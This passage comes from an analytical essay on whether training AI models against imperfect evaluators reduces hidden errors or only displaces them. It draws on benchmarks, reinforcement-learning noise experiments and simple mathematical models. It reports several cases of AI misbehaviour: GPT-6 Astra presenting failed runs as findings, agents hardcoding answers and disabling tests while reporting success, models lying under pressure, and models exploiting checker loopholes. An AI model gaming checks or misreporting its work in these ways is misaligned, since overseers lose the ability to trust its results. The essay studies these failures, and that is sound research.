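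In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Epoch's staff found the mistake because they were grading the work closely.

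Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. So even the highest general capability scores don't guarantee acceptable work on a particular job.

AI has improved faster at freelance work, starting from a lower base. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Some of the gain comes from better software around the models.

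Both tests measure total failures, which are falling on the Remote Labor Index. They don't separate errors that a client would spot at once from errors that would surface months later. But the objection's arithmetic guarantees fewer escaped errors only when the total falls below the old number of escaped errors, and about 84% of the index's projects still fail.

### Fewer errors, or the same errors on harder tasks?

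Defenders of the claim can accept every improvement described so far. They reply that people give better models harder tasks, and that the errors evaluators miss may move to those tasks too.

| | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks | Escaped errors per 100 tasks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, escaped errors per 100 tasks | 4 | 15 | 40 | |
| Newer model, escaped errors per 100 tasks | 1 | 5 | 20 | |
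| Older model's workload | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.2 |
| Newer model, same workload | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Newer model, harder workload | 30% | 40% | 30% | 8.3 |

The newer model is at least twice as good at every task length. On the old workload, escaped errors fall from 6.2 per 100 tasks to 1.8. But if its owners start giving it long tasks, which they never trusted the older model to do, the rate rises to 8.3. The rate per task rises here because the tasks have changed, whereas the claim about total errors requires only that the model do more work.

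Whether that counts against the model depends partly on the comparison. The newer model is always the better choice of the two for a given job. But estimating how often delegated work will turn out to have a hidden flaw requires the last column, which a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks can't provide.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) ran into this limit when they measured reward hacking in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder that also contained the tests, so an agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. A May 2026 version of the paper, which adds newer models, finds no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Models generally cheated less as they solved more of the problems, so the researchers can't rule out that cheating is being "pushed to harder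 tasks over time". On a fixed set of problems, the rate would fall whether models were cheating less overall or had shifted their cheating to harder tasks.

Some of their own data may point to displacement. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions, so even a good honest solution could fail. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers on four of those nine problems but on only one of the other 145, of which it solved 77% properly. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker solver, hardcoded answers on three of the nine and three of the 145. So GPT-5's low rate of hardcoding on the sound problems may be in good part because it rarely got stuck. But nine problems is a very small sample, and a test that no honest answer can pass differs somewhat from a task that is merely difficult.

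A benchmark that drops tasks once models master them has the opposite bias. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The decision makes sense, but if every mastered task leaves the test, the average score can stay flat even as models improve.

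To tell whether errors have been reduced or only displaced, researchers would have to run older and newer models on the same wide range of tasks and report escaped errors at each level of difficulty. Zhao and colleagues come close, with several models and reference programs from 1,500 to 110,000 lines, but they report the effects of capability and size separately, so their results don't show whether stronger models narrow the gap as much on the longest tasks as on the short ones. Even with a full breakdown, researchers would need records from deployed systems to learn how much long and difficult work people actually hand over.

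## Caught and missed errors may have the same causes

Training against an evaluator can reduce the errors it misses if they come from the same weakness as the errors it catches. A model that tends to misread specifications will sometimes write a program that crashes and sometimes one that runs but does the wrong thing. A test may catch only the crash, but if training makes the model read more carefully, both problems become rarer. Carelessness and poor reasoning could also cause both kinds of error. Critics of the claim therefore expect training to repair weaknesses, while its defenders expect it to remove mostly the errors that evaluators catch. If the critics are right, training even one model against one unchanging evaluator should make missed errors rarer, so their objection doesn't depend on a new generation of models.

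### Two rates of decline

Suppose a model is careless on a fifth of its tasks. When it is careless, it has a 35% chance of making an error the evaluator catches and a 15% chance of making one the evaluator misses. When it is careful, it makes no errors. Caught errors then occur on 7% of all tasks and missed errors on 3%. If training halves how often the model is careless, these rates fall to 3.5% and 1.5%. Missed errors remain 30% of all errors, because carelessness causes both kinds in fixed proportions.

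Real models have more than one weakness, and training may fix some faster than others. In a simple version of this, caught errors occur on a share *A*·exp(−*a*·*c*) of tasks and escaped errors on a share *B*·exp(−*b*·*c*), where *c* is training progress, *A* and *B* are the starting rates, and *a* and *b* set how fast each rate declines. Escaped errors decline whenever *b* is above zero. The ratio of escaped to caught errors is (*B*/*A*)·exp((*a* − *b*)·*c*), so the share of errors that escape rises whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

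With *A* = 7%, *B* = 3%, *a* = 1 and *c* = 2, the outcome depends on *b* as follows.

| | Caught errors (% of tasks) | Escaped errors (% of tasks) | Escaped share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.0 | 3.0 | 30% |
| After training, *b* = 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 30% |
| After training, *b* = 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 54% |
| After training, *b* = 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 76% |
| After training, *b* = −0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 83% |

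With *b* = 0.5, training removes nearly two-thirds of the escaped errors, but those left make up more than half of all remaining errors. Partly shared causes are therefore enough to refute the rate claim but not the composition claim. To refute both, critics would have to show that escaped errors decline at least as fast as caught ones.

The ratio *b*/*a* can be calculated from counts of caught and escaped errors before and after training, without measuring training progress, which is hard to do. It equals the logarithm of the factor by which escaped errors fell, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which caught errors fell. In the earlier example, caught errors fell from 70 to 5 and escaped errors from 30 to 15, so *b*/*a* is ln 2 / ln 14, or about 0.26.

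A constant *b* is a strong assumption, though. Suppose half the escaped errors come from carelessness and decline as fast as the caught ones, while the other half have a cause that training doesn't affect. At *c* = 2, escaped errors have fallen from 3% to 1.7%. Someone who fitted a single curve to that drop would predict about 1% at *c* = 4, but the true figure would be 1.5%, and further training would not lower it.

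For missed errors to fall along with caught ones, training also has to weaken their shared cause. The careless attempts above pass 65% of the time and the careful ones always pass, so training favors care. But if a habit makes attempts pass more often than honest work does, as with the polished fakes in the earlier example, training strengthens the habit and makes any other errors it causes more common.

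### Bugs that slip past the tests

If caught and missed errors have the same causes, bugs that users find after a release should resemble the ones testers find before it. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs of each kind from the same open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. A program sorted the bugs into the two groups using their labels, the wording of the reports and who had filed them. The researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand and disagreed with 12.

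The code around escaped bugs and caught bugs was about equally long and complex, and differed mainly in its history. In a random pair of one escaped and one caught bug, the escaped bug was in the older function about 81% of the time in the C and C++ projects and about 69% of the time in Java. In C and C++, escaped bugs also tended to be in code that developers had changed more often and that had a longer record of bugs. A model trained on these measurements could tell escaped from caught bugs quite reliably, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, and is 1 at best) of 0.91 for C and C++ and 0.86 for Java.

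Some of the age difference probably arises because a bug that users report has usually had time to ship. Cotroneo and colleagues offer a further explanation, which is that old code depends on unwritten assumptions, for example about the order in which things happen. A change can look right and pass every test while violating one of them. The mistake may be quite ordinary, and it escapes because the tests don't recreate the conditions that expose it.

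This explanation only partly supports the critics. A programmer who makes fewer mistakes will presumably leave fewer of both kinds. But knowing a project's unwritten assumptions is a separate skill, and programmers can't learn it from tests that never depend on those assumptions. The repair times suggest that the skill matters. The median escaped bug took 25 days to close in C and C++ and 28 in Java, while the median caught bug took 14 days in both groups, though about the same number of people worked on each kind of bug. Cotroneo and colleagues think the extra time goes into reconstructing the context.

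All this would fit a *b* that is positive but smaller than *a*. But the study can't measure either rate, because it describes where bugs occur and doesn't follow programmers as they improve.

AI-written code may not follow the same pattern. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions, each made up of a human-written function from a public project and an AI model's version written from the same description. The AI versions were about half as long. Their defects were mostly simple and repetitive, such as unused parameters, while the human code had more of the problems typical of old, much-revised projects. An automatic checker can easily find unused parameters, so developers would catch many of these defects if they ran one during training.

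A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, still produced defects on about two-thirds of 600 tasks from the same study and security warnings on about a third. The researchers had picked tasks that tend to cause trouble, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. But the problem isn't confined to the older models in the comparison.

### Does skill carry over to work nobody can check?

The critics' case would be stronger if training on checkable tasks also improved work that no test can grade. A programmer writing on LessWrong in 2026 thinks it does. The programmer uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day, often to discuss software design, where there is no answer key and the programmer doesn't know the best design in advance. The programmer finds Sol better at these discussions than the models before it, which were better than their own predecessors. As far as the programmer knows, the main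 difference between these models is more reinforcement learning on scored tasks.

The bad habits from that training seemed to spread less. Sol cheated so much on METR's standard test of how long a task a model can complete that METR could not give it a meaningful score, but the programmer had never seen it cheat in ordinary use. The programmer concludes that the skill generalizes further than the misconduct, and suspects that models behave differently when a task looks like it will be graded.

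This is one person's impression, but it has some outside support from the software's users, who don't care which model suggested a design and complain when they dislike the result. Users who are happy after a few months may still run into design faults that take years to cause trouble.

Replies to the essay raised the more basic problem that software design may not go unchecked in training. One researcher thought AI companies probably use AI judges with rubrics to grade it too, in which case its improvement doesn't show transfer. Another suggested a late stage of training on human experts' preferences. The programmer accepted that AI judges are common and explained that the essay's term for this training covered any method that scores outcomes. That makes the example much less useful for the objection, because design may have improved through training against evaluators that could assess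 it.

A third reply described a setup closer to a graded task. The commenter had written a few hundred tests, told a model to keep working until all of them passed, and returned hours later to a message reporting success. The model had disabled 15 tests it considered impossible and written the expected answers for 10 others directly into the program. Yet the commenter was usually happy with the results when working closely with the model. So skill may well carry over to unchecked work, and the higher hidden scores of stronger models on SpecBench also suggest this. But a model that behaves well in conversation may not do so when it has tests to satisfy.

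### Accuracy without honesty

More knowledge can't prevent a model from making a false statement when it already has the right answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures inaccuracy and dishonesty separately. In each of 1,500 examples, it gives a model a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. It also asks the model about the same fact several times without pressure, and counts a consistent answer as the model's belief. The model is inaccurate if its belief is wrong, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. For example, a model is accurate but dishonest if it correctly puts the 2020 US poverty rate at 11.4% when asked plainly, but writes under pressure that the rate was below 5%.

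Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (correlation −0.60). If one underlying weakness caused both wrong beliefs and lies, both should have declined.

The negative correlation may exaggerate the difference. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, so a model that knows more has more opportunities to lie. Computing power is a poor measure of training against evaluators, because it includes pretraining, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. A lie under pressure counts as a missed error only if the reader can't check it.

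The wide differences among capable models matter more for the objection. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Ren and colleagues think developers' design decisions and fine-tuning explain the higher honesty scores better than capability does. If so, honesty improves when developers train for it, and we can't expect a model to be honest just because it is accurate.

### Knowing more and guessing less

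When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it can abstain or guess. A user who can't check the answer can easily see that "I don't know" is a failure, but can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one. Abstentions therefore correspond roughly to caught errors, and wrong guesses to missed ones.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measured both in *AA-Omniscience*. They asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions, gave them no access to search, and told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. They define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered only partly or declined to answer. A model that knows little can have a low rate and still give many wrong answers, so the last column below converts the rate into wrong answers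 per 100 questions. The figures for the two newer models come from a September 2026 analysis (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |

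Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also fewer than half as many wrong ones. Fable 5 gave four times as many correct answers as Haiku and was wrong just as often.

The two Fable models are the more interesting pair because one is an update of the other. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher. Abstentions and partial answers, which are visible failures, fell from about 12.6 per 100 questions to 9, while wrong answers, which are hidden failures, rose from 22 to almost 24. This is the pattern in the row of the earlier table where *b* is negative. The change is small and comes from a single benchmark, and outsiders don't know what Anthropic altered between the two versions. But it is at least a real case of a more accurate model giving more wrong answers to the same kind of question.

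Higher accuracy has come with fewer wrong answers in one of Google's models but not in another. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 and had a net score of 13, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This implies about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, no fewer than Grok 4 gave, despite the higher accuracy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out to about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but dropping easy questions should have made the test harder. Google evidently reduced guessing far more than it increased knowledge.

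The way developers score answers can encourage models to guess. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) analyzes a rule under which a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. If a model has probability *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is *q* − λ(1 − *q*), so it should answer only when *q* is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is zero with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1, and 90% with a penalty of 9.

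Training experiments mostly fit this prediction. *TruthRL* (2025) used a penalty of 1 and tried different rewards for abstaining. Models hallucinated more when abstaining was penalized and abstained too often when it was rewarded. When abstaining scored zero, they became more accurate and gave fewer overconfident wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Accuracy and restraint can therefore improve together, but these experiments rewarded both.

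*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers raised models' scores on reasoning tests but made them less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. This is better evidence that caught and missed errors have separate causes than any comparison of products, because it shows the effect of the training itself. Adding artificial unanswerable maths problems to the training reduced the damage, because the evaluator could then detect that kind of error.

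Asking for caution afterwards seems to do much less. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned leading models that wrong answers would carry severe penalties, but the models still almost never abstained. Always answering may have been sensible on the school maths problems, which such models nearly always solve, but it is harder to justify on the medical and graduate-level science questions.

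### One habit, several kinds of error

Shared causes don't always favor the critics. If training rewards a bad habit in one place, the habit may appear in others.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether learning to reward hack leads to wider misconduct. One experiment compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family. Both had trained on programming tasks, but only one had learned to cheat. The other experiment trained GPT-4o on examples of such cheating. The researchers then tested the models for deception on three other sets of tasks and concluded that learning to cheat causes some wider misconduct.

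The spread was limited. On the paper's main measure of misalignment, the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat scored 0%, the same as its honest counterpart. However, a feature inside the model that the paper links to a "toxic persona" did become more active. A researcher who replied to the LessWrong essay also used some of the same kinds of test to look for wider misconduct in a model during training, and found none. But that model had seldom succeeded at cheating, so it had little opportunity to learn the habit.

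The evidence that misconduct spreads is thus weaker than the evidence that skill spreads, but the mechanism is the one the critics rely on. An evaluator that rejects most cheating may also discourage cheating it can't detect. If it accepts enough cheating, though, it may encourage forms that nobody trained for, which would make *b* negative in the two-rate model.

### Which errors are likely to fall together

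Caught and missed errors are most likely to share a cause when they are slips. A model that often drops minus signs will drop some in code that the tests run and some in code they don't. Most evaluators catch enough of these mistakes that careful attempts pass more often, so training can teach the model to check signs. That habit doesn't depend on which lines the tests cover, so *b* could be close to *a* for slips.

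Lack of skill is probably similar, though less uniform. Better reasoning should help with hidden parts of a task as well as visible ones. But some hidden parts require knowledge that the visible ones don't, such as what old code assumes but doesn't document, and others involve requirements that no evaluator checks. Missed errors in these parts may decline slowly or not at all.

Training reduces guessing, overselling and gaming a test only if the evaluator catches them often enough that honesty earns a higher reward. A model that knows more has less to guess about, but it can still give more wrong answers than before on what it doesn't know, as Fable 5.1 did.

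An error can also move from one group to another when developers change the scoring. A guess is worth making if a wrong answer carries no penalty, but may not be if it loses a point. Because training removes slips fastest, a growing share of the escaped errors will be ones that training can't correct or has rewarded. Experiments on lightly trained models may therefore make the critics' case look stronger than it would be after much more training against the same evaluator.

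## An imperfect evaluator can still teach correctness

An evaluator doesn't have to catch every error to teach a model to be right. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so the evaluator only needs to pass correct attempts more often than wrong ones. Critics of the claim argue that training then makes correct answers more common, and that the evaluator's mistakes only slow this down. If so, more training can make up for a worse evaluator.

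In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) state this argument mathematically. They ask whether an evaluator's mistakes affect only how fast a model learns or also what it eventually learns.

### The learning equation

In the simplest case, a model answers a problem wrongly with probability *p*. The evaluator accepts right answers with probability *r* and wrong answers with probability *w*, and Youden's index is *J* = *r* − *w*. (Here *r* and *w* replace the earlier *t* and *f*, because *t* now stands for time, and *p* is now the chance of a wrong answer.) A perfect evaluator has a *J* of 1. An evaluator that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *J* of 0, whether it accepts 10% of both or 90% of both. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, *J* is negative.

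The average score over many attempts is *r* − *Jp*. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ, a right answer gets an average advantage of *Jp*/σ and a wrong answer gets −*J*(1 − *p*)/σ, so the gap between them is *J*/σ. From this gap, Rad and colleagues derive how the chance of a wrong answer changes during training:

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *J*/σ is how much better right answers score than wrong ones. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears once because training relies on the contrast between right and wrong attempts, which is scarce when nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. It appears again because training adjusts the log-odds of an answer, and the same adjustment moves a probability of 50% much further than one of 1% or 99%. The minus sign means that errors become rarer when *J* is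 positive.

If the evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.6. For a problem the model gets wrong half the time, d*p*/d*t* is then about −0.077η, compared with −0.125η for a perfect evaluator, so the model learns about 61% as fast. Once the model is wrong only 10% of the time, the rate slows to −0.013η, so the last errors take much longer to remove than the first.

Only *J* can change sign on the right-hand side, so there are three regimes. If *J* is positive, wrong answers die out. If *J* is zero, the model drifts without learning anything systematic. If *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues sum up the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that the size of *J* affects how quickly wrong answers die out but not whether they do.

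If this equation described all training, it would refute both the composition claim and the rate claim. If an evaluator accepts a fixed share *w* of all wrong answers, and the model answers a share *p* of tasks wrongly, errors escape on *wp* of tasks. As *p* falls, escaped errors fall in proportion and remain the same share of all errors. The critics' arguments from shared causes and greater capability did not guarantee either result.

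The equation holds only if the model sometimes gets the problem right, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Many developers also penalize the model for drifting too far from its original version, and errors then settle somewhere between zero and their original rate. Most importantly, the evaluator must be equally likely to accept every wrong answer, whatever the answer looks like.

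### Testing the three regimes

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against the problem's tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random to set the rates of false negatives (correct programs that the evaluator rejects) and false positives. They tested the trained model on 594 other problems without flipping any verdicts, and averaged five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of these problems on the first attempt.

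| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at *J* = 0, as the equation predicts. A *J* of 0.3 was enough for the model to improve, even with an evaluator that accepted 70% of wrong programs. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one after 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. Rad and colleagues take no position on what happens eventually, so the experiment supports the predicted direction better than the predicted endpoint.

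The equation can also explain why the two runs with a *J* of 0.3 ended at different scores. On a problem the model gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.44 for the evaluator that accepts too much and 0.19 for the one that rejects too much. The gap between right and wrong answers, *J*/σ, is therefore more than twice as large for the stricter evaluator. On hard problems, accepting wrong answers slows learning more than rejecting right ones, even when *J* is the same.

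### Small losses up to about 30% noise

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026) reports a similar experiment with a larger model, Qwen3 8B. The researchers used MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each. At a chosen rate, they reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. A reversal rate of 30% corresponds to a *J* of 0.4, and a rate of 50% to a *J* of 0. Without reversals, the model's best average share of tests passed was 90.0%.

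| Results reversed | *J* | Change in best score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

A run's best score can overstate its performance, because chance may have raised the score at that point. At two fixed points late in training, the average loss in score was still within 1 point up to 20% noise and about 2 points at 30%, but the intervals were wider. At 20% noise, the interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. All these intervals reflect differences between training runs scored on the same 90 validation problems, so they leave out the uncertainty about other problems. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold.

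Even at 50% noise, the model improved from 48.7% to a best score of 59.9%. This is consistent with the theory because the noise didn't affect one part of the reward. The model always lost a quarter of a point when it didn't put its program in a code block, so it could still learn to format its answers.

Reversing the results of a whole group of attempts is also a mild kind of mistake. It reverses the lesson from that group, but correct lessons outnumber reversed ones as long as fewer than half the groups are affected. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups. They had only two runs with individual reversals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

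Some earlier researchers even reported that models could learn from training data in which every answer was wrong. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that later work traced this result to the checker, which had wrongly rejected some correct answers, so the supposedly wrong data contained right ones.

Plesner and colleagues redrew their noise each time the model returned to a problem, so no particular wrong answer passed reliably. They also tried replacing the tests with an AI judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the model's best score was 87.1%. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores from the judge kept rising. They did only one run with each judge, and the results don't show how the model raised its scores from the smaller one. But an evaluator with random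 errors and a positive *J* shouldn't make the model get worse while its scores from the evaluator rise.

### Mistakes a model can learn to trigger

The noise that Rad's and Plesner's teams added was random, so a model could not learn to trigger it the way it can learn to trigger systematic errors.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two on problems whose correct answers they always knew. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact checker and introduced one fault at a time. This table gives the percentage of new problems the trained models answered correctly on a single attempt.

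| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

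Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still had more to learn when training stopped. Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic.

Systematic false positives were far more harmful. When the checker accepted approximate answers, by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. Almost all attempts then had the same score, so every advantage was close to zero and progress stopped, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The models were still better at arithmetic than before training, but much worse than models trained with an exact checker.

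Performance collapsed when the password was "python", because the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of adding the word to a normal solution. The reward therefore strengthened a way of answering that produced wrong numbers. "Certainly" hurt performance less because it naturally comes before an ordinary worked solution.

Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the password. To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, they recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. A common phrase that went with bad answers led to collapse, while one that went with good answers usually led to a plateau. A rare phrase that went with bad answers tended to disappear, because the model learned to answer correctly before it learned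 to exploit the phrase.

Two of these phrases show how much the result of training depends on how often a phrase appeared beforehand. Answers containing "reason step by" and "let me verify" were worse than average by almost the same amount. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and the model ended up repeating its instructions and getting 2% of problems right. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model ended up getting 89% right.

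The checker's initial error rate could not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues modified the checker that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted them on only one side of the right answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, yet the models did worse, probably because the reward pushed them consistently in one direction. The researchers found the same mix of delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter model.

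Some systematic false positives did little harm. When the checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, the models usually couldn't produce that length reliably, and the main effect was slower training.

### How the same *J* can lead to opposite results

A simple replicator model, borrowed from the study of evolution, can reconcile these findings. In it, a type of answer becomes more common if it passes more often than the average answer. After time *t*, each type's share is proportional to its starting share times exp(*at*), where *a* is its probability of passing.

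Suppose there are three types of answer. Correct answers pass 90% of the time and common errors 10%. Rare errors pass 95% of the time, perhaps because they exploit something the evaluator can't check. Half of all answers are correct at the start, and a tenth of the errors are rare. The evaluator then accepts 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95%, or 18.5%, of wrong answers. *J* is therefore 0.90 − 0.185, or about 0.72, which looks very safe.

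But rare errors pass more often than correct answers, so they eventually overtake them. If the rare errors passed 85% of the time instead, the starting *J* would be almost the same, but they would never overtake the correct answers.

| | Correct (%) | Common errors (%) | Rare errors (%) | Escaped errors per 100 answers | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare errors pass 95% of the time** | | | | | |
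| Start | 50.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 0.72 |
| Time 5 | 87.3 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.05 |
| Time 50 | 45.1 | 0.0 | 54.9 | 52.2 | −0.05 |
| **Rare errors pass 85% of the time** | | | | | |
| Start | 50.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 0.73 |
| Time 5 | 91.4 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 0.18 |
| Time 50 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

In the 95% case, accuracy first climbs from 50% to almost 88%. By then the common errors are nearly gone, and most of those left are the kind the evaluator accepts. *J* has fallen to zero, although the evaluator has not changed. After that *J* is negative and accuracy declines. The sign of *J* always matches the direction in which accuracy is moving, as in Rad and colleagues' equation, but its starting value doesn't predict what will happen later. Their experiments couldn't show this because they kept the error rates fixed.

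Training still reduces rare errors in the 85% case, but slowly. They first rise from 5% to about 7% of answers, because they pass more often than the average answer, and they decline only once the average pass rate exceeds 85%. Relative to correct answers, they shrink at one-sixteenth the rate of common errors. The share of errors that escape rises from 17.5% to 85%, so the composition claim is true, but the rate claim is false because escaped errors fall from 8.8 to 0.7 per 100 answers.

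In the 95% case, both claims are true even while accuracy is improving. Anyone who measured only accuracy at time 5 would conclude that training had been a great success. In the two-rate model described earlier, the 95% case corresponds to a negative *b* and the 85% case to a small positive *b*.

An evaluator that accepts 40% of every kind of error would have a *J* of only 0.5 in this example, well below 0.72. Training against it would still eliminate all the errors, because none of them would pass as often as a correct answer. The long-run result depends on how the pass rate of the most often accepted kind of error compares with that of correct work. Accepting more correct work can therefore help too. If correct answers passed 97% of the time, even the errors that pass 95% of the time would disappear.

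Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that always accepted correct answers but accepted the "python" answers only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models ignored the trick and learned almost normally.

### When right and wrong answers earn the same reward

But the replicator model can't explain the full collapse with "python". In that case, correct answers and "python" answers both passed every time, so under the model neither should have gained on the other. The model treats each type of answer as separate, but a neural network uses the same weights to produce all of them, so a training step that makes one type more likely also affects the others.

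Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this situation. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training against an automatic check.) They assume that the evaluator accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Wrong answers then become a larger share of accepted answers exactly when

(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q*‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

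G stands for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. Each *s* is the change to the model's weights that most quickly makes that group more likely, and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q*. Accepted errors can therefore help meet the condition for their own growth, although the condition can stop holding as the model changes.

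Correct answers can become more common even as they make up a smaller share of accepted answers, if the total number of accepted answers rises quickly enough. Hidden errors can also become more common even as they make up a smaller share of accepted answers. Suppose correct answers rise from 30% to 70% of attempts while accepted errors rise from 10% to 20%. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 25% to 22%, but users encounter twice as many hidden errors per task.

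Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the training record whether this is happening. The record contains the problems, the answers, the verdicts and everything calculated from them, and none of it depends on which accepted answers are correct. A run with many accepted errors could therefore produce the same record as a run with none. For the same reason, no automatic correction that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

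The proof still leaves room to improve correctness, because people usually know something about a task besides the evaluator's verdicts. Moya and colleagues show that independent checks on some of the accepted answers can be enough to reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers at the same time. In their experiment with a language model, training had raised the reward while lowering correctness, and a correction based on such checks reversed this. The proof does mean, however, that developers can't calculate *J* from training scores alone.

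### A trial with real test suites

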